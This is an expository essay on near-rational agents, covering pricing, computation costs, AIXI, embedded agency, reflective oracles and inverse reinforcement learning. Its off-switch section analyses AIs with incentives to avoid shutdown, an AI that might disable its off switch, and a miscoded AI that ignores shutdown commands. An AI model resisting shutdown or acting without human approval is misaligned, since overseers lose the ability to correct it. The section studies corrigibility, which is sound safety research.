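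In this example, the effect of pricing errors on output shrinks smoothly to zero as the errors do. But judging irrationality by lost profit can mislead, because the rise in output is 0.4 times the square root of the share of profit lost. Reducing the loss a hundredfold therefore reduces the effect on output only tenfold. An economist who found that firms were within a quarter of one percent of maximum profit could reasonably call them rational and still be wrong about the business cycle. *Demand disturbances and aggregate fluctuations* finds the same sensitivity to small departures from rationality in a competitive market if some firms follow the nearly rational rule of hiring and producing more when demand rises. Finding out how many real firms behave this way requires data.

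### When thinking has a price

Savage, who worried about the bettor computing a remote digit of π, also wondered whether decision theory could account for the effort of thinking. He suspected that doing so would "entail paradox" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but could not prove it. Halpern and Pass account for this effort by having players choose programs and subtracting a penalty for running each program from its payoff.

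Charging for computation gives sensible results when there is only one player. Suppose someone can win $2 by correctly saying whether a number is prime, lose $1,000 by answering wrongly, or take $1 for declining to answer. A player who can compute for free always works out the answer, but one who must pay for computation should take the dollar once the number is large enough.

Even a small penalty for randomizing can leave a two-player game with no equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Now suppose that running a program that randomizes gives a player a slightly lower payoff than running one that always makes the same move. If the opponent plays each move a third of the time, every move does equally well on average, so a player does better by always playing rock and avoiding the penalty. Against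 any other mix, some fixed move is a best reply and also avoids the penalty. Neither player will therefore randomize in equilibrium. But if neither randomizes, at least one of them could do better by switching to a different move, so there is no equilibrium.

Halpern and Pass show that the same thing happens if long computations reduce a player's payoff but randomizing does not. A program that tosses a fair coin at most $n$ times can produce only probabilities that are whole multiples of $1/2^n$, so it cannot produce exactly one third. It can get very close, for example by tossing twice, assigning a move to each of three results and trying again after two tails. But if it has to stop after 10,000 tosses, its probabilities are still slightly unequal, and an opponent can exploit the difference with a simple fixed move.

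These examples have no exact equilibrium. If randomizing lowers a player's payoff by 0.001, two players who mix their moves equally can each gain at most 0.001 by switching, so they are still in an approximate equilibrium. Halpern and Pass also prove that an exact equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions if randomizing carries no penalty. Their players remain ideal in one respect, since they know which program is best without any penalty for working it out. Adding a penalty for that choice would raise Savage's question again.

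### Where near-rational play stays near equilibrium

In all these cases the agents react to one another, and small departures from the ideal assumptions can change the prediction. In backward induction and the e-mail argument, each step relies on the one before it, so doubt at one end can change behavior at all the other steps. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium depends on an exact tie between the three moves, and any difference in cost breaks the tie. A firm near its best price faces a near tie too, because a range of prices earns almost the same profit.

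Predictions are more reliable when the best choice is clearly better than the alternatives. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns at least 1 point more than cooperating. A player who comes within 0.02 points of the best average can therefore cooperate at most 2 percent of the time, although the same tolerance permits full cooperation over 100 rounds.

Payoffs are also stable in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player gets more than ε below this value, and because one player's loss is the other's gain, neither gets more than ε above it. Limited memory need not change payoffs much in long repeated games. According to Neyman, a player with more memory than its opponent gains little lasting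 advantage unless its memory is roughly exponentially larger. With a large enough advantage, it can learn to predict the moves of a machine with less memory and beat it every time.

Professional tennis players are a likely example of good enough randomizing. They switch the direction of their serves too often for the sequence to be random. As Halpern and Pass point out, a receiver has to concentrate to find the pattern and exploit it, so imperfect randomness can persist.

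In markets, the effect of irrational agents depends largely on how the rational agents respond to them. The firms in the pricing example held back because some of their competitors did. Suppose instead that each firm's best price increase is twice the rise in money minus the average price increase, so that it raises its price more when others raise theirs less. If a fifth of firms again do nothing after a 4 percent rise in money, the rest raise their prices by 4.4 percent and output rises by only 0.4 percent, because the rational firms offset most of the error.

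In Radner's work on cartels, small departures from rationality have large effects in some industries and small effects in others. A few firms in a long-lived industry can sustain a cartel if they accept slightly less than the maximum profit. If the number of firms is large compared with the industry's lifetime, every approximate equilibrium is close to the competitive one, even with the same tolerance for lost profit.

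## Universal agents placed inside the world they model

Game theorists usually assume that players know what game they are playing. Hutter designed AIXI in 2000 for the opposite case, in which an agent knows only that some computer program could describe its surroundings. AIXI takes the usual idealizations of rational agency to their extreme, so it is a good model in which to relax them one at a time.

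### What AIXI does

Suppose the agent's life ends at step $m$ and it is now at step $k$. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give its next action as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \dots + r_m\right] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program that stands for one way the world might work, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ favors simple worlds. A 100-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 110-bit program.
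- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The last sum includes only the programs that, when $U$ feeds them the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$, output exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ in question. A program that gets the past wrong drops out, which is how AIXI learns.
- $[r_k + \dots + r_m]$ is the total reward from now until the end.
- The alternating sums and maxima are the planning. AIXI averages over what the world might send back and assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step.
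- $\arg\max$ picks the action with the highest result.

Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the past. Under the first, which is 10 bits long, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right gives nothing. Under the second, which is 12 bits long, the right button gives a reward of 3 and the left gives nothing. AIXI weights the shorter program four times as heavily as the longer one, so the expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, and AIXI presses left.

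Hutter proved that if some program describes the world, AIXI's forecasts of the reward from its own behavior become accurate in the long run. He also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. AIXI also gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Hutter later proposed with Shane Legg, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

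### A prior that never washes out

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which is determined by $U$. The choice of $U$ hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing it changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice can matter permanently for an agent that acts.

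Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, however bad, and construct a "dogmatic" prior around it. The prior puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from it. Every other computable world keeps some weight. With their parameter $\varepsilon$ set to 0.01, the agent is about 99 percent sure that a departure would be ruinous. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, departing is then worth at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01. If the agent expects more than 0.01 from the policy, it keeps following it. The normal world and the ruinous one look identical to an agent that never departs, so experience never changes its mind.

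Suppose the task is to guess bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior earns a third of the available reward forever, even though it predicts its own reward very accurately. Guessing by coin toss would earn half on average.

The claims to optimality do not help. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal among the computable environments, because for any two different policies, some computable environment rewards one and punishes the other where they first differ. The intelligence score depends on $U$, and for some choices of $U$ an agent that does nothing scores very close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory".

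A dogmatic machine seems an unnatural choice of $U$, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that $U$ can run an ordinary machine's programs with little translation does not exclude such a machine, since at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the translation takes seven bits. The translation in the other direction is longer, but it is still short if the policy is simple.

A narrower guarantee still holds for an agent that considers only Markov decision processes in which no mistake is permanent, and that looks further and further ahead as it ages. Such an agent learns to act optimally whatever its prior over those processes. AIXI considers a much broader class of environments, so even in a Markov decision process a dogmatic prior can keep it in any loop that yields some reward. Forcing AIXI to explore helps, but then it must sometimes take actions that it considers very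 likely to be disastrous. Kosoy encountered this same difficulty with traps. AIXI's actions therefore depend on the choice of prior, even though the predictions it learns to make are robust to it.

### Limits on computation

No program can compute AIXI's actions, but Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to its intelligence score. Their proof uses a lookup table of AIXI's first actions and relies on discounting to make later actions unimportant. With a discount factor of 0.99, the table must cover 459 steps to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. Even if the world can send only two different signals at each step, the table needs more than $10^{138}$ entries, and filling them in requires already knowing AIXI's actions.

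Hutter's own time-bounded version of AIXI, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per action. It needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps to choose each action, so with a limit of 100 bits it needs about $10^{30} \cdot t$ steps. Both results show that something computable is close to the ideal, but they don't make it likely that any machine people could build is close to it.

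Logical induction, which Demski cited in defense of agent foundations, starts from a limited reasoner instead. If the remote digit of π in Savage's bet is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with a weaker one.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner must buy or sell at its own price. Suppose it keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents for later and later digits. If sevens turn up a tenth of the time, a trader who sells a share in each statement makes 5 cents on average, or about $50 over 1,000 digits, and the profit grows without limit. The paper's logical induction criterion rules this out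 by requiring that no trading strategy computable in polynomial time (roughly, efficiently) can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If no efficient method predicts the digits, the price has to approach 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it combines a growing number of traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader has no reason to trade. They derived many properties from this one criterion. For example, the reasoner comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, and its beliefs become fully consistent in the limit.

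This is a real correction of the Galilean kind, because the ideal reasoner is the limit of reasoners that a computer could run. But Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical", since it wastes resources and has poor bounds on how fast its beliefs improve. It also makes no decisions, including about what to think about next. A bettor could use it to set a sensible price for a bet on the digit, but not to decide whether to spend an afternoon computing the digit.

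### An agent outside its own hypotheses

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons and can hold every possible game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Their second character, Emmy, lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an exact model of it. The world may also contain copies of her, and it can alter the machinery she thinks with.

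Even choosing becomes hard to define for Emmy. Suppose she can take either $5 or $10 and wants the money. If she knows her own program well enough to be certain she will take the $5, the probability of any outcome given that she takes the $10 is 0/0.

Reasoning by proof can be worse. Suppose a program searches for a proof that taking $5 pays more than taking $10, and takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Let $P$ be the statement "if it takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0." If $P$ has a proof, the program finds it and takes the $5. The first half of $P$ is then true because the program gets $5, and the second half is true because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. This argument proves that if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any statement for which this can be proved has a proof. Given enough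 time to search, the program therefore finds a proof of $P$ and takes the $5.

AIXI avoids this problem because it is outside the world it models, but this causes another problem when that world contains a second AIXI. Every hypothesis AIXI considers is a program, and no program can compute what AIXI does, so neither agent's hypotheses include a world containing the other. Both therefore fail the grain-of-truth condition, which requires an agent to give the true state of affairs some positive prior probability. The proof that AIXI learns to predict no longer applies, though this does not show that it would predict badly.

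The obvious way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions too, by applying the simplicity prior to the whole stream of actions and observations. Researchers had generally assumed that this fails. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tested this assumption on a world where the signal always equals the agent's action, which is either 0 or 1. They showed that for some sequences of actions the agent never settles on this rule, and the probability it assigns to the correct signal repeatedly falls short of 1 by some fixed margin.

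The cause is a technicality of the prior, whose probabilities for the next signal being 0 or 1 add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Suppose the prior gives 0.6 to the correct echo, 0.01 to the wrong one, and the remaining 0.39 to no further output. Normalizing the prior divides the first two probabilities by their sum, 0.61, which raises the correct echo to 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this change the agent learns the echo and every other deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Whether it can also learn environments that involve chance is an open problem.

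The failure also depends on an adversary choosing the actions. The sequences that cause it are uncomputable, and a real agent of this kind chooses its own actions and may never produce one. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. Their result removes a guarantee but does not show that self-prediction breaks AIXI.

### Restoring the grain of truth

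Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if they know which repeated game they are playing and each has a grain of truth about the others, meaning that each gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. Finding a rich set of hypotheses that meets the second condition proved very hard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why simply adding the missing policies fails. Adding a player's best policy to its opponent's hypotheses changes the opponent's beliefs and so its best policy, which may now be missing from the first player's hypotheses, and so on.

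*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) avoids the circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can query about one another. A program can query whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, even if that program uses the same oracle. The oracle must return yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller, but it may return a random answer if the probability is exactly $p$.

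A program could query the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. If the oracle instead answers by a fair coin toss, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the only case where either answer is allowed.

Programs with access to such an oracle form a set of hypotheses large enough to include the ideal agents that reason about that set. Two of these reflective agents can therefore each include the other among their hypotheses. A program can approximate a suitable oracle better and better, although there is no way to tell from its output how good the current answer is. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI lacks even this kind of approximation. The repair depends on exact ties and on randomizing that does not reduce an agent's utility. Rock-paper-scissors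 lost its equilibrium once randomizing reduced utility, and these proofs do not cover agents in that situation.

An agent with a dogmatic prior can keep playing badly even if that prior contains a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues consider matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them, the matcher, wins if the coins match. If neither player knows the rules, some dogmatic priors lead the matcher to repeat heads, heads, tails forever and the other player to always show heads. The matcher wins two rounds in three and never learns that it could win them all by sticking to heads, and its opponent never learns that it could also win every round.

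The players approach equilibrium in any computable game if they use Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampling agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again, which makes it explore. The 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem about known games. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) later filled that gap.

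Ideal learners still come to predict their world when it contains other ideal learners. Showing this took new mathematics, and the result still assumes that the agents have unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter call that assumption a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how such an agent would think about improving itself.

### Playing against a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues give each player 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The standard analysis treats the other player's choice as fixed, so defecting always earns 1 more point. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice it does compares 2 points with 1 and cooperates.

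Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that reason in the second way without being told that they face a copy. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes that include its own policy. Suppose an agent thinks the other player is a copy with probability $p$ and an unrelated player otherwise. Cooperating scores 1 more than defecting against a copy and 1 less against an unrelated player, so its expected advantage is $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$. The agent cooperates if $p$ is above one half.

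In their example, two identical agents play round after round but care only about the current one, so neither has a reputation to protect. Each starts with a probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy. If $\alpha$ is below one half, both defect at first. But copies always make matching moves and strangers only sometimes do, so each matching round raises $p$. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy defects in the first $k$ rounds against a defector. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the agents start to cooperate if

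$$\alpha > \frac{m_k}{1 + m_k}.$$

For instance, suppose policies that always defect against a defector have 5 percent of the prior, and half of the remaining weight switches to cooperation at each round. After four rounds, $m_4$ is about 0.109. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, that is just low enough for the agents to cooperate from the fifth round on. If $\alpha$ were 0.04, they would defect forever, because $m_k$ never falls below 0.05.

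It is tempting to conclude that agents cooperate once we stop pretending that they stand outside the world. But these agents also use evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken it. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. An agent with exactly the same beliefs about universes and copies, but with the causal rule, would hold the probability of the other player's cooperation fixed while comparing its options. It would find that defecting pays 1 more, and defect. Meulemans and colleagues say that they chose the evidential rule partly because it opens paths to cooperation that the causal rule closes. (They also find it closer to today's AI models, which predict actions and observations in a single sequence.)

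The evidential rule alone does not produce cooperation, however. If an agent's prior treats its own policy as independent of everyone else's, its action is no evidence about theirs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an agent behaves just like a standard one, even though it includes itself in its model of the world. Embeddedness gives the agent a reason to expect its policy to be connected to others'. A universe with two copies of one agent takes roughly half as many bits to describe as a universe with two different agents of similar complexity, so a preference for simple hypotheses favors copies. Given that connection, the evidential rule leads the agent to cooperate. Someone who rejects evidential reasoning can accept all the mathematics of embedded agents and still defect.

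Emmy's 0/0 also arises here, because once both agents are certain to cooperate, the probability that one defects given that the other does is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define it as a limit by giving mutual cooperation a probability of $1 - \varepsilon$ and mutual defection a probability of $\varepsilon$, then letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. Defecting then always implies that the other player defects too, so cooperating is best. They call the result an embedded equilibrium.

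But suppose $\varepsilon$ is instead the probability that this agent defects and the other cooperates. The limit is again certain mutual cooperation, yet now defecting would yield 3. The two sequences approach the same beliefs but lead to opposite actions, and since nobody defects, neither player ever sees evidence about which is right. Meulemans and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the players share a view of how their policies might be related. This assumption is easy to defend for exact copies running the same deterministic program, because one cannot defect while the other cooperates. Agents that are merely similar can act differently, so the case for cooperating depends on how often one would defect while the other cooperates.

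## Inferences that assume humans are nearly rational

Some AI systems are meant to serve a person whose goals they do not fully know. Such a system has to learn the goals from what the person does, which requires a model of how goals lead to actions. In the usual model, the person chooses perfectly or almost perfectly. This idealization of the human can mislead the AI.

### Letting the human decide

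An AI with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off (power-seeking theorems generalize this argument). *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes making the AI unsure of its goal instead. The AI in the game wants whatever the human wants and is considering an action whose value to the human, $U$, only the human knows. It can act, which yields $U$, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and let the human allow it or switch the AI off.

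A perfectly rational human allows the action only if $U$ is not negative, so deferring is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. This is at least as much as the value of acting, $E[U]$, and the value of stopping, 0. If the AI thinks $U$ could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than either, even if the AI is very confident that the action is good.

Suppose the AI's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Acting has an expected value of 1 and a 16 percent chance of doing harm. Deferring has an expected value of 1.083 because the human vetoes the harmful cases, so the AI's whole incentive to defer is 0.083.

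Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $p$, whatever $U$ is. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, analyze humans of this kind for any beliefs the AI might have. Let $G = E[\max(U,0)]$ be the expected gain from good actions and $L = E[\max(-U,0)]$ the expected loss from bad ones. Acting is worth $G - L$ and deferring is worth $(1-p)G - pL$, so deferring beats acting when

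$$p < \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

With a mean of 1, $G$ is 1.083 and $L$ is 0.083, so the AI should act on its own once the human errs more than 7.1 percent of the time. With a mean of 2, that threshold falls to 0.42 percent. As the AI becomes more confident, the human has fewer bad actions to catch, and each mistaken veto loses more value.

The value of deferring changes smoothly with $p$. With a mean of 1, deferring is better than acting alone by 0.002 at an error rate of 7 percent and worse by 0.010 at 8 percent. An AI that slightly misjudges the human therefore loses almost nothing by its own measure, but it can switch from deferring to acting alone. At the threshold, an AI that defers carries out a harmful action about 1.1 percent of the time, while one that acts alone does so 16 percent of the time. Their average values are equal only because the human also vetoes some good actions. Anyone who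 wanted the off switch as protection against harm would prefer the AI that defers.

Whether it is safe to idealize the human as perfectly rational therefore depends on the order of two limits. An AI with fixed beliefs ends up deferring as the human's error rate shrinks to zero. But if the error rate stays fixed while the AI becomes ever more certain that the action is good, it ends up acting alone. The second case is a concern for an AI that keeps learning about the human from other sources. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such sources, and that an AI with access to them might disable its off switch, learn more and then decide. Designers cannot solve this by keeping the AI very uncertain, because it would then be of little use.

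### What kind of mistakes the human makes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not think that an AI should always defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also modeled a "noisily rational" human, who allows the action with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more noise. This human is often wrong when little is at stake and rarely wrong when much is.

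If the AI's beliefs are normal with a positive mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, deferring beats acting as long as $\beta$ is below $\sigma^2/(2\mu)$. When $\beta$ equals $\sigma^2/(2\mu)$, the human allows an action worth $u$ with probability $f(u)/(f(u)+f(-u))$, where $f$ is the density of the AI's beliefs. Averaging over $u$ gives deferring a value of exactly $\mu$, the same as acting. The human also errs overall as often as the AI would by always acting.

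| Mean of $U$ | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Highest tolerable error rate if mistakes ignore the stakes | Highest tolerable error rate if mistakes are mostly in close cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.083 | 7.1% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.008 | 0.42% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3.0004 | 0.013% | 0.13% |

As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the kind of departure from rationality matters as well as its size. With a mean of 3, the AI can tolerate about ten times as many mistakes from a noisily rational human as from one who errs regardless of the stakes. In both models, the AI can still tolerate fewer mistakes as it becomes more confident.

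### Errors in the AI and private information

The argument also assumes that the AI is uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the human and a safe one is worth 1. Only the human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely. One AI in ten has a sign error in its code and values the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$. Even if that AI learns $\theta$ from the human, it prefers the risky action whatever $\theta$ is. When $\theta$ is 1, it takes that action, which is worth −50 to the human. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty AI has no incentive to obey it.

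Carey argues that people want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers made a mistake, but the theorem assumes they made none. Hard-coding the AI to obey the shutdown command helps in his example, but not if the AI can avoid the state in which the command works. Carey also considers compensating the AI for shutdown with exactly the reward it expected from continuing. The AI would then be indifferent between the two, so even a slight net gain or loss from avoiding the button would determine whether it did so.

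Deference can fail even when the human is perfectly rational and the code has no errors. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which an AI helps a human delete files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs from running the code are as follows.

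| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the human does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. If the AI could tell the human which code it has, it could always wait for approval, and the average would be 2.

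Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer to a human without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows, and need never defer if the AI knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In one variant, a version number can be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. The AI always defers when the human sees only the first digit, but when the human sees the full number, the best plan has the AI run one of the two types of code without asking. Allowing a limited number of messages can also reduce deference. More information or communication never lowers the average payoff the human and the AI share, even when it reduces human control.

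Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, also questions the assumption that the AI is rational. The argument for deferring resembles a theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. That theorem requires an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases can prefer not to learn. So can an agent that accepts it might update wrongly, as an embedded agent with limited computing power reasonably would.

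Neth also points out that deferring differs from learning. Suppose an AI assistant thinks that a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly reliable user is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2 percent chance that the user's answer is misleading, the AI should book without asking rather than defer. It would still lose nothing by asking if it remained free to ignore the answer, but that would not protect the user. The proposal was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but Neth objects that they now have to specify the AI's prior over those preferences correctly.

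He also claims that any chance of misleading answers removes the guarantee. This is true if the AI's confidence can be chosen after that chance is fixed. But if the AI's confidence has a known limit, a low enough error rate restores the guarantee in this simple game.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behavior. The most common behavioral models assume that the person acts optimally or is Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger $\beta$ means less noise. A third model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that the person values reward but otherwise acts as randomly as possible.

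Inferring people's preferences from their behavior requires some assumption about how they choose. Suppose a walker takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half. This behavior fits equally well with a person who wants to stay dry and chooses well, one who wants to get wet but always picks the option they like least, and one who has no preferences and follows a habit. Watching more walks would not distinguish them, because all three would make the same choice every time.

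*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows in general terms that observing a person's behavior cannot, by itself, rule out any reward function. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner, which is any rule that turns reward functions into policies. For every policy and every $R$, some planner turns $R$ into that policy, such as the planner that ignores $R$ and always produces that policy. Whatever an AI then does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

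One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as AIXI does, and show that the habit and the perverse walker survive. If a programming language can express a few basic operations briefly, such as negating a reward or picking the best immediate action, then three degenerate explanations are among the simplest:

- a planner that ignores a reward of zero,
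- a planner that greedily maximizes a reward for doing whatever the person in fact does,
- a planner that minimizes the negative of that reward.

Reversing both the goal and the planner in any explanation of behavior gives another explanation that is about as complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the conjecture that a realistic account of someone's goals and biases is more complex than degenerate accounts. They conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, which it cannot get from observation.

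### How accurate the model of the human must be

Assuming near-rationality is one way to supply the missing information, but a wrong assumption can hurt inference more than the irrationality itself does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in simulations that irrational behavior sometimes helps an observer who knows its kind. Treating every person as Boltzmann-rational hurt inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one case, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one farther away, and an observer who assumes they are rational wrongly concludes that the distant reward is not much better.

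In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in the model of the human leads to a small error in the inferred reward. Their learner chooses the reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ that make the observed actions most probable under its assumed policy $\tilde\pi$. The person's true policy is $\pi^*$, and the true parameters are $\theta^*$. Hong and colleagues measure the gap between $\tilde\pi$ and $\pi^*$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

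Their negative theorem holds for any decision process with continuous actions, any data set, any assumed model and any $\varepsilon > 0$. There is always a human policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the model in every state and for every reward, and that makes each observed action the most likely one in its state. With this policy, however, the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the human's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data, and it is hard to see why a real bias would affect only those actions.

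Their positive theorem assumes that a unique $\theta^*$ best fits the data under the true model. It also assumes that both policies are strongly log-concave in the parameters. This means that for every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability, as a function of $\theta$, curves downward at least as sharply as $-\frac{c}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ for some constant $c > 0$. Then

$$E\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,E_s\!\left[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right].$$

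The left side averages over data sets the person might produce, and the right side averages over the states the person visits, with the policies evaluated at $\theta^*$. Roughly, the second condition means that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

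A linear bound can still be too large to use. For a person whose discount factor differs from the assumed one, they bound the divergence by

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this comes to 500, which is useless as a guarantee. Their experiments were more encouraging. They recorded ten people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. As the learner's model moved from near-optimal play toward the imitated policy, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. The learner had only one unknown number to infer, however, which was the position of the landing pad.

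Much of the difficulty returns when the reward can be almost anything. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) requires the inferred reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. A learner that assumes optimal behavior meets this requirement only if the assumption is exactly right. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational behavior meets it for any person who takes every action with some positive probability and the best actions most often. This second learner can recover the ranking of all policies only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, although its value of $\beta$ can be wrong.

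A nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although Skalse and Abate had expected it to. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), proves this using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1. If the discount factor is even slightly wrong, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred and true rewards. The theorem applies if actions affect what happens next, the learner may infer any reward function, and the behavioral model is unaffected by potential shaping, as all three common models are.

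Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Let $\Phi$ be 1,000 in one room and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.99, entering the room adds 990 and leaving it at the next step subtracts 1,000, which is worth 990 when discounted. The two cancel, so behavior gives no evidence about whether the extra reward is there. If the right discount factor is 0.98, the same visit is worth 990 − 980 = 10. An AI that inferred this reward using 0.99 and then planned with 0.98 would take a detour to visit the room, even if nothing the person cares about is worth more than 1. If the error in the discount factor is smaller, a larger $\Phi$ has the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how actions change the world, if the model of behavior depends on rewards only through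 their average over the possible next states.

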